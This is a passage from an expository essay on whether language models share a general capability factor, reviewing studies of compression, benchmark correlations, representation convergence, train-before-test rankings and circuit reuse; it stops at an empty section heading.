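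Most language models process each token through a fixed series of layers, so the model can't use a procedure in a late layer for an earlier step in the same pass. If tasks need multiplication at different stages, the model may need several copies of the multiplication procedure, even if compression favours sharing one.

### Do models with lower loss score higher?

A link between loss and test scores could exist without shared machinery, although people often treat it as evidence for sharing. In the quantization model, a network that learns more separate quanta predicts text better and also passes more tests.

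The link between compression and benchmark scores is strong, at least for models that have had only pretraining. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well 31 public models compressed recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They measured compression in bits per character because models split text into tokens differently, and they used text newer than the models' training data.

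Average scores rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell. The correlation was −0.93, and a model's average score typically differed from the line by about three percentage points. The correlation is based on at most 19 models, because the other 12 specialised in code or mathematics and were tested only in their own area. Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted. Huang and colleagues suspected that these models had been trained on some of the test questions, and left them out of the mathematics fit.

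The strength of the correlation depended on the type of text. It was much weaker when mathematics scores were compared with compression of web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. For MMLU, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. Compression of one kind of text is therefore not a complete measure of ability in every subject, which is consistent with the narrower factors that some benchmark studies find.

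In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) controlled the training more closely by using the same mixture of English and Chinese text for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They tested saved versions of each model on 12 benchmarks during training. A small model after long training and a large model after short training got about the same scores if their losses were equal. The same pattern held for 28 smaller models trained from scratch on different amounts of text.

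Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved steadily from the start, while scores on the other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, GSM8K and their Chinese counterparts, so models began to do better than guessing on exam questions and word problems in two languages at about the same loss.

In this experiment, a single number, the model's loss, predicted performance on every benchmark. But all the models learned from the same mixture of text, and learning abilities in the same order would also produce this result. Du and colleagues warn that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, and cite earlier work in which changing the text weakened the link between loss and performance.

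Later papers question what the link between compression and ability means. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) found that a logarithmic curve described coding ability better than a straight line. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) suggests that models with low training loss score well because the benchmarks statistically resemble the training text. If so, a model could do well on both without any general procedure.

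### Equal loss, unequal abilities

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of data. In November 2026 he proposed loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, as a shared measure of progress across companies. He also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code.

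Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection is that loss does not reflect what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning.

The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's essay. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two companies measured loss on different text, so you can compare losses only within a company.

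| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss alone would stop GPT-4.5, the weaker model, before o3.

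Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, though a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison. He credits OpenAI's progress in those years almost entirely to later training and the shift to reasoning models.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimate that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The capability index did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心, so a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in ability.

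The same gap exists outside the two companies. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its loss after pretraining and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages instead of code. Release date stands in for everything else that improved over those 18 months, so the estimate can't show which methods raised the scores.

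Part of the explanation is that loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens don't require much reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult deduction, and a better model raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 90%. This saves log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, on that token, but only 0.003 bits per token on average. If the model needs three bits per token overall, its loss falls by only about 0.1%, even though it gets the deduction right far more often.

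A model's loss can also get worse without its abilities declining. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

None of this refutes the argument that compression favours shared machinery. Pretraining may build general procedures that later training teaches a model to use well. Two models with the same loss could then have very different scores, which Pachocki's account would allow. But in that case the general factor would have to reflect more than how well models compress text.

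### Do better networks become more alike?

Evidence about machinery has to come from inside networks. For each input, a network produces long lists of numbers, called representations, that later parts of the network use. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

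"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different neural networks come to represent data in similar ways. Fewer solutions work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks can also get closer to the best solution. Finally, training tends to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

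Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to become more alike, so their argument depends on a pressure towards simple solutions that remains even when a network has plenty of room. If networks shared machinery only because they were short of space, larger networks should share less.

To measure alignment, they took pictures with captions, gave the pictures to vision networks and gave the captions to language models. For each item i, they found the k items with the most similar representations in each network. If S_i and T_i are the two lists of neighbours, the alignment over n items is

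(1/n) Σ |S_i ∩ T_i| / k,

which is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists. If a picture of a lighthouse has ten nearest neighbours in the vision network, and two of their captions are also among the ten nearest to its own caption in the language model, that item scores 0.2. With a thousand items and ten neighbours, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

Language models that predicted text better were more closely aligned with vision networks, although neither had been trained on the other's data. But the highest alignment scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues did not settle whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or reflected real differences.

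Even perfect alignment between networks would not show that different tasks use the same parts of one network, which is the question that matters for the general factor. Two networks could represent the same inputs similarly because both had learned the same collection of separate procedures.

Later tests have narrowed the finding. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that common similarity measures tend to rise with network size, even when the representations being compared have no real relationship. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for randomly shuffled data, convergence in the overall shape of the representations largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that a model's performance is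 linked to its alignment only on the neighbour-based measure.

There are philosophical objections too. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the underlying reality as a probability distribution over events, but a distribution isn't a representation, so it's unclear what it would mean for representations to converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. A pattern of activity that appears whenever a network is shown a horse might stand for horses, or for horses and anything that looks like a horse in poor light. The paper recommends studying how networks use their representations in tasks, which is also necessary for answering the question about shared skills.

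### Good performance without sharing

Compression alone does not show what kind of structure a system has found. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) discusses a program that makes .zip files, which exploits repeated strings without any grasp of the subject, and concludes that compression alone does not determine what is understood. A language model could likewise lower its loss with many local shortcuts.

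Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that each draw one picture, such as a skull, by computing the colour of every point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used ordinary gradient training to make other networks draw the same pictures.

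The pictures were nearly identical, but the networks worked very differently. In the evolved skull network, changing a single parameter could open the mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture without matching any meaningful feature. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, because it splits one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, into unconnected pieces and mixes features that should be independent.

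A picture of a symmetrical skull is a simple case for the argument that sharing machinery saves bits, since one procedure could draw both halves. The trained network didn't use a shared procedure, and its loss didn't reward one, because the loss measured only the finished picture. A language model has far more to learn and much less spare capacity, so it may share more. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that large models also have fractured representations, which would hurt their ability to generalise and learn new things, but their experiments used small picture networks and don't show how common the problem is.

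### What deleting a skill would remove

If tasks share machinery, a network should keep a shared procedure as long as any task needs it. In the earlier example, 20 tasks use one procedure of 10,000 bits, and each task needs 500 bits to call it. If each task also needs 2,000 bits of its own, the whole set takes 60,000 bits. If a developer then removes one task from the training data, the network saves only that task's 2,500 bits. The other 19 tasks still need the shared procedure and still provide most of the training for it, so their scores should barely change.

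A model with just one of the skills would need the whole shared procedure and that skill's private part. Together these take 12,000 bits, so the model would use a fifth of the storage to do a twentieth of the tasks.

These predictions fail if the network has kept separate copies of the procedure. One way to check is to retrain the network on a skill it has lost. If it lost only the part specific to that skill, it should recover the skill from relatively few examples, because the general procedure is still there. If the skill was a separate unit, as in the simplest version of the quantization model, the network would have to learn all of it again.

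## The view that no common ability is needed

Abilities could also rise together without any shared skills, common order or general machinery. Developers might improve a model's abilities in law, algebra and programming through separate work, each with its own data and staff. Companies that can afford more of this work in one area can usually afford more in the others, so scores would correlate across areas, just as wealthy countries tend to have both good hospitals and good railways.

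### What the algebra guarantees

If every correlation in a table is positive, the first principal component has a positive weight on every test. This follows from a theorem about positive matrices by the mathematicians Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius. For correlations, the reason is easy to see. The variance of a weighted sum of test scores is

Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j r_ij,

which the first component's weights make as large as possible. Suppose some weights are positive and others negative. Each pair with opposite signs then lowers the total, because r_ij is positive. Making all the weights positive raises the variance, so the mixed weights weren't the best ones. With two tests that correlate at 0.5, weights of 0.71 and −0.71 give a variance of 0.5, while 0.71 and 0.71 give 1.5.

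So if all the correlations are positive, every test must have a positive weight on the first component, and the positive weights are not a separate discovery. The theorem also implies that every later component has both positive and negative weights, because its weights must be at right angles to the first component's, which are all positive.

The theorem doesn't fix the size of the first component. In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi tested how large a general factor would be if correlations were positive but otherwise random. He drew the ten correlations among five imaginary tests at random between 0 and 1, discarding any set that real data couldn't produce. He then generated scores for 1,000 simulated people and fitted a single factor. Across 1,000 such sets of correlations, the factor accounted for 47% of the variance on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average was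 43% with six tests, and 29% with five tests whose correlations were all below 0.5.

The usual figure for people, 40 to 50%, is therefore about what random positive correlations among five or six tests would give. The figures for language models are higher. Ilić and Gignac's 66% came from twelve tests, which makes it harder to get by chance than it would be with five or six, because the share in the simulation fell as the number of tests grew. A single factor also fits random correlation tables badly. In the first table Shalizi generated, the loadings implied a correlation of 0.52 between the first and fifth tests, but the actual value was 0.24.

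The algebra leaves open why the correlations are positive at all, and why they are so strong. Suppose every developer had the same budget and divided it among K skills. More money for law would mean less for algebra. Because the spending always adds up to the same total, the variance of the sum is zero, so if all the skills vary equally and every pair correlates at r,

K + K(K − 1)r = 0, which gives r = −1/(K − 1).

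For twelve skills, that is −0.09. A theory without a common ability has to explain how the correlation gets from there to 0.73.

### A budget in place of an ability

One answer is that budgets differ enormously. Suppose developer i has a budget B_i and spends a share f_ij of it on skill j. Suppose also that the score on benchmark j rises with the logarithm of that spending:

x_ij = log B_i + log f_ij.

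Let V be the variance of log B across developers and v the variance of log f. If the shares vary independently of one another and of the budget, which is roughly possible when there are many skills, any two benchmarks correlate at

r = V/(V + v).

If budgets typically differ from the average by a factor of ten (one standard deviation), a correlation of 0.73 allows the shares to differ by a factor of four. Developers could therefore have very different priorities and still produce a strong positive manifold, even if no skill helped another. But among developers whose budgets typically differ only by a factor of two, the same differences in priorities would give a correlation of just 0.2.

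"Budget" here means any resource that a developer can put into every skill, including chips, staff and time. In a footnote, Shalizi makes a similar point about people. Verbal, spatial and problem-solving abilities could use separate parts of the brain, depend on separate genes and improve only with separate practice, yet still correlate because nutrition, illness and schooling affect all three. The general factor would then measure the quality of a child's environment.

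Krakauer lists several ways the same thing could happen with language models. Developers design each model to improve on the last, and they train on overlapping text from the internet. This overlap keeps v small in the formula, because developers who use mostly the same text can't differ much in which skills they emphasise. Developers also know the popular benchmarks in advance, so they all tend to work on the same skills.

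The choice of benchmarks can strengthen the pattern too. In Shalizi's first random table, one test had a loading of only 0.28. Dropping it raised the factor's share of the variance from 56% to 68%, though nothing about the imaginary people had changed. Benchmark makers could unintentionally have a similar effect, because a test on which weak models beat strong ones looks faulty and is unlikely to stay on a leaderboard.

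### Correcting for release date

If budgets cause the correlations, the correlations should be much weaker among models with similar resources. Outsiders rarely know what a model cost, but they can use its release date as a rough substitute for cost.

Krakauer collected scores for 39 major models released from 2019 to 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, and only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept each model's distance above or below it. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Scores on MATH rose by 34 points a year.

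With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations were still positive, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares this mean with 0.82 for the raw scores, but that figure appears to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. By the formula for the first component's share, a 90% share for five benchmarks implies a mean correlation of about 0.87, so the real drop in mean correlation was probably larger.

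Even so, most of the pattern remained. That doesn't prove that a common ability causes it, because models released in the same month can differ greatly in size and cost. Subtracting a straight line may also leave part of the trend over time in place. Krakauer found that the best scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond followed an S-shaped curve more closely than a line. If scores on several benchmarks speed up and level off at similar times, models from the same period will all lie above the line, or all below it, on each benchmark, and this alone would make the remaining scores correlate.

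Krakauer warns that such small samples make the conclusions provisional. One check was to shuffle the scores within each benchmark 10,000 times, which removes any real correlation. With 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained more than 41% of the variance in only 5% of the shuffles. It explained 90% in the real data, so the general factor itself is not due to chance.

The evidence for a recent decline is weaker. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released over the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers beginning to specialise. But with so few models, chance could explain the difference. Even when the scores of seven models are shuffled, the first component accounts for more than 58% of the variance one time in twenty. The later models were also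 closer to full marks on some benchmarks, which leaves less variation to correlate.

Krakauer also removed the first component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24 across all ten. Krakauer reads this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities, but most of the pattern is an arithmetic consequence of removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to almost zero, which forces the average correlation to be close to −1/4.

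MATH still correlated with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53. This suggests one narrower ability for hard reasoning and another for carrying out procedures, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

### Separating size from capabilities

Kearns corrected for model size, measured by number of parameters, instead of date, and used a much larger sample of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The scores came from 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes parsing logical expressions, spotting sarcasm and working out which shape a piece of code would draw. The correction weakened the correlations and reduced the largest eigenvalue by about a fifth.

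Kearns suspected that the dominant factor in earlier studies was mostly a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor model has no place for size, so the factors are free to absorb it. Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes size a cause of each capability:

c_ik = w_k log n_i + e_ik,

x_ij = Σ_k L_jk c_ik + noise.

Here n_i is the number of parameters in model i, and w_k measures how strongly size affects capability k. The term e_ik lets two models of the same size differ in capability k, and the loading L_jk links that capability to task j. Before fitting the statistical model, Kearns transformed the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for scores levelling off near 100%.

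In the ordinary factor model, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that separating size from capabilities removed a misleading dominant factor.

Another result in the same thesis casts doubt on that explanation. Kearns also fitted a model that used the transformed scores but left out size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. This split is almost identical to the one with size included, so it must come from transforming the scores. These models also allow factors to correlate, and all three of the largest still rose with size, so a general factor could lie behind them.

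The thesis also contains evidence that models of the same size differ in ways that carry over from task to task. Kearns left out one of the 19 tasks at a time and predicted the top fifth of the scores on it. For every task, predictions based on capabilities estimated from the other 18 were more accurate than predictions based on size alone, and the average squared error was about a third as large.

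Those differences could still come from resources, because the number of parameters doesn't show how much text a developer used or how good that text was. Hardy and colleagues linked about 40% of the variance in leaderboard scores to size. Another 9% or so depended on who contributed the model, which mattered more than its architecture.

### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each requires completely different work, but developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

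AI has been narrow at some times and more general at others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was better than any human at Go but couldn't do anything else. Early large language models learned to predict fairly unfiltered web text and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI looked for evidence in its own collection of scores, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight results. It estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component explained about half of the variance. The second was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights for operating a computer and doing office work, and negative weights for understanding video and for very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called this second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

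Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model works through a long programming task with software tools, but its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. This is some evidence for the contingent world, because in a deep world the work on coding should have improved mathematics too.

Epoch AI calls the evidence weak. It is weaker still because any second component must have weights of both signs, so some benchmarks were bound to appear opposed to others. A model with a high score on this component may still be good at mathematics, just less good than its performance on office work would suggest.

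Epoch AI considers developers' spending a better clue. Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, such as simulated tasks from particular industries, and they would have less need for it if one ability governed everything. But this training might also improve skills outside those industries, in which case the spending would be compatible with a deep world.

Another test would be to check whether the general factor predicts models' scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Tests that make the best models look bad also get more attention, so the known examples are a biased sample.

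Gevers and Daelemans (2026) come fairly close to such a test in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They gave 23 open models four popular commonsense benchmarks and eight smaller tasks that call for similar reasoning. They then checked whether the benchmarks helped predict scores on the smaller tasks, beyond what a model's size and its results on unrelated tests could predict. The benchmarks helped most in predicting how well models worked out a character's false beliefs and judged whether a story was physically plausible. Results on sarcasm and on speakers' emotions remained hard to predict, as the contingent view implies for skills that nobody had worked to improve. However, the emotion task had only 31 questions and the sarcasm task about 100, so noise may be the reason.

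Gevers and Daelemans also found little sign that a benchmark about social situations predicts performance on social tasks better than one about physical objects does. This fits the contingent view less well, because the social benchmark should be the better predictor if developers improved social and physical reasoning separately.

### Giving every model the same preparation

On the contingent view, high scores come from the work that developers put into each skill. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) showed in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that models differ in how well their training prepared them for particular kinds of test, which distorts comparisons between them. Developers do this using knowledge of the tasks, not the test questions themselves, so it isn't cheating. If such preparation caused the general factor, giving every model the same preparation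 should weaken or remove the factor.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks covering language, common sense, science, medicine and mathematics. They trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions, 1,464 copies in all, then tested each copy on the same benchmark's test questions.

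They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without the extra training, τ averaged 0.52, meaning that two benchmarks ranked about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With the extra training, it averaged 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The biggest outlier was NQ-Open, a test of factual questions, whose average τ with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

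The scores also became more one-dimensional. The first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among the 26 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The second component's share fell from 13% to 7%. Unequal preparation had therefore made the general factor look weaker than it was, and some of the apparent narrower abilities may only have reflected which tests a model's training resembled.

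The extra training didn't create the common ranking. Zhang and colleagues ranked models by how well they predicted new text before the extra training. Among models that had only been pretrained, these rankings agreed with the later benchmark rankings at an average τ of 0.78. Among instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, probably because instruction tuning makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their test scores.

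A large set of training questions doesn't seem essential either. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from training on a single example and then using reinforcement learning on the benchmark's remaining questions. Rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests, became much more alike.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the contingent view. If a model's score on a task depended only on how much training it had received for that task, equal training should have removed most of the differences between models. Instead, the remaining differences put the models in nearly the same order on 24 benchmarks. Something the models had before the extra training helped them learn tasks of every kind.

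Whatever makes the scores rise together needn't be an ability in the ordinary sense. A larger network might have more room to learn whatever a developer teaches it, with no skill contributing to any other. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference, and their scores on the first component rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. In the budget formula, equal preparation reduces v, the variation in priorities, but not V, the variation in overall resources. The correlation should then rise, as it did. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, says the nature of the dominant factor is an open question and lists data quality, architecture and training methods as possible contributors alongside scale.

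Zhang and colleagues left out six benchmarks because of anomalies, such as training that failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. Dropping odd tests tends to strengthen a general factor, so this may also have contributed a little to the result. The study also couldn't include the strongest commercial models, which outsiders often can't train. Because each score came from a separate copy of the model, the experiment measures how well a model learns each task, but not whether learning one task changes its performance on another.

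### If every skill has its own price

If no two benchmarks share a skill, developers have to work on each benchmark separately to raise its score, and training that improves one score should have almost no effect on the others.

If the contingent view is right, specialised models should also be cheap to build. If twelve skills each cost the same to build, a model with one of them should cost a twelfth as much as a model with all twelve. In a deep world the specialist would cost about as much as the generalist, because the developer would have to build the same general ability for both. Epoch AI notes that there are a few prominent specialised models, mainly for programming, but most leading models try to do everything. This is only slight evidence against the contingent view, since customers may prefer to use one model.

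If this view is right, a developer could leave out one of the twelve skills simply by not funding it. The developer could then spend about 9% more on each of the other eleven, so scores on those should stay the same or rise slightly. Skills that no customer wants should lag behind, even in the largest models.

The train-before-test results suggest an intermediate possibility, in which developers build one large, well-trained network and then train it separately on each skill. Enlarging the network would make every skill easier to learn, so the general factor would be strong. But training the network on chemistry would still not improve its performance in law, and a developer could leave chemistry out without weakening any other skill.

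## Do different tasks use the same internal machinery?

Benchmark scores can't show whether two tasks draw on the same component skills, so researchers have looked for evidence inside networks.

### How researchers find a circuit

Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block of many thousands of neurons, which processes each token separately. Every part adds its output to a running total that later parts use. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation.

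Researchers use activation patching to find which parts of a network matter for a task. They write pairs of inputs that differ in one important respect. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They run the network on both and record the activity of every part. Then they run the first input again, but give one part the activity it had on the second. If the network's preference for "are" shrinks, that part matters for the task.

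A cruder method is to set the part's activity to zero. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn that activity is seldom zero in normal use, so zeroing a part can disrupt the whole network even if the part does nothing for the task.

Large networks have too many parts to patch one at a time, so most recent studies estimate all the effects at once:

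effect of a part ≈ (its activity on input 1 − its activity on input 2) × (change in the network's preference per unit of that activity).

If a neuron's activity is 3 on the first sentence and 1 on the second, and each unit of activity adds 0.2 to the preference for "are", patching in the second value should lower that preference by about 0.4. Researchers keep the highest-scoring parts as the circuit.

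They can then check whether the circuit is enough by itself. They run the first input and give every part outside the circuit its activity from the second. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0),

where m is the intact network's preference for the right answer, m_0 is its preference when everything comes from the second input, and m_C is the result with only the circuit left alone. If these are 4, −4 and 2.8, F is 6.8/8, or 0.85, which is the level that Hanna and colleagues required.

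### What counts as reuse

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts in the two combined. Two circuits of 100 parts that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. Two random circuits that each contain 1% of the network would have an overlap of about 0.005, so nearly every real pair overlaps more than expected by chance.

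Two tasks' circuits can overlap more than chance would predict, though, because some components serve every task. The overlap suggests a shared skill only if it exceeds the two tasks' overlap with unrelated tasks. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that in one model, Gemma-3-12B, the circuits for any two text-grading tasks shared about half of their components or more. Circuits from two halves of the same task's examples, which indicate how high overlap can go, overlapped at least as much.

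In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) show that how much tasks appear to share depends heavily on which parts of the model are compared. They found circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task almost as much as removing its own, with a difference of 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points depending on the method for finding circuits. When the parts were single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. Only the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark, shared many neurons.

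Neurons also have the drawback that few of them recur across examples of the same task. Those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and blocks. Overlap also depends on the method used to find the circuits. With heads and blocks, two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped at just 0.23, while one of those methods gave circuits for different tasks that overlapped at 0.56. An overlap figure therefore means little until you compare it with others from the same study.

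### An early case of reuse

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 384 attention heads. In the names task, the prompt is something like "Matthew and Robert went out. Robert gave a ring to", and the correct next word is "Matthew". In the colours task, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model should give the colour of the pencil.

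Both tasks involve picking one word from several candidates, and the model does them in similar steps. In the names task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Inhibition heads use that output to make later heads, called mover heads, attend less to "Robert". The mover heads then copy the remaining name into the answer. In the colours task, the repeated word is "pencil", and heads that collect information from the question direct the mover heads to the right colour.

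Of the 32 heads that mattered most in at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered in both. If the model had used heads at random, the two circuits would have shared about two heads. Li and Subramani object that a shared head may be one that every task needs. Merullo and colleagues partly answer this objection with two other tasks, choosing a plausible year for a war to end and naming capital cities. Only 17% to 25% of the parts in those circuits also appeared in the circuits for names or colours. But the two other tasks depend heavily on feed-forward blocks, which the main comparison left out, so some of the difference comes from which parts were compared.

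The repair experiment is better evidence than the 78% figure. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colours in the list, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they spread their effect over all three colours. Merullo and colleagues forced three of these heads, and another head that lowers the probability of any word it attends to, to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised it to 81.5% and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names task. This shows that the mover heads respond to the same signal in both tasks. It isn't a way to make a better model, because the researchers had to point the heads at the wrong answers themselves.

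That result comes from one small model and two tasks that the researchers picked because the strategies looked alike. Even among GPT-2 models, the overlap shrank with size. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task, five were shared in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Heads of the same types still performed much of the computation for both tasks, so the largest model may have several copies of one procedure, which the argument from compression allows when a network has spare capacity.

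Hanna and colleagues later included both tasks among ten that they studied in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median overlap between circuits was 0.11, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about a fifth of their connections. Counting shared connections is a stricter test than counting shared heads. Tasks that test grammar and word knowledge overlapped with each other only slightly more, at 0.15. But when the researchers used one task's circuit to do another task, circuits for grammar and word knowledge worked better on other tasks of that kind than on reasoning or facts. A few shared connections may therefore affect performance more than their number suggests.

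### Parts that serve many tasks

Induction heads are the best-known general-purpose parts of language models. When a token comes up again, an induction head attends to whatever followed it the first time, which helps the network continue a repeated pattern. Researchers at Anthropic described them in 2022 and linked them to models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, induction heads contributed to the names, colours and years tasks.

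Function vectors, which Liu and colleagues used to predict learning curves, point to another general mechanism. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts with several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and averaged the output of a small set of attention heads. Adding the resulting vector while the model processed a new prompt with no examples made it produce opposites. Mostly the same heads carried the vectors for many tasks, but each task had its own vector. The shared heads seem to represent which task to do, and the ability to do it could still depend on other parts of the model.

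Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) looked at features, which are patterns of activity in a model that tend to correspond to a recognisable idea. When Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same features for smallness and for opposites were active each time, along with separate features for the language of the answer. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active both in plain sums and when the model predicted a journal's year of publication from its volume number. However, these examples come from hand-picked prompts. When Li and Subramani built circuits from features in a small model, the circuits were about as task-specific as circuits built from neurons.

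Arithmetic also shows reuse at the level of neurons. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compared the neurons used for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap across all three formats was highest among a small group of top-ranked neurons and fell as lower-ranked ones were added to the circuits. This pattern held for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so each operation seems to have a small core of neurons that works in all three formats.

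A single network can have both general and specialised parts. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) found neurons that ranked among the most influential for all seven of its tasks. In at least four models, switching off a task's other influential neurons lowered accuracy on that task and hardly affected the other six. This resembles the version of Thomson's model in which every test uses a common core plus some bonds of its own.

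### Parts that serve one kind of task

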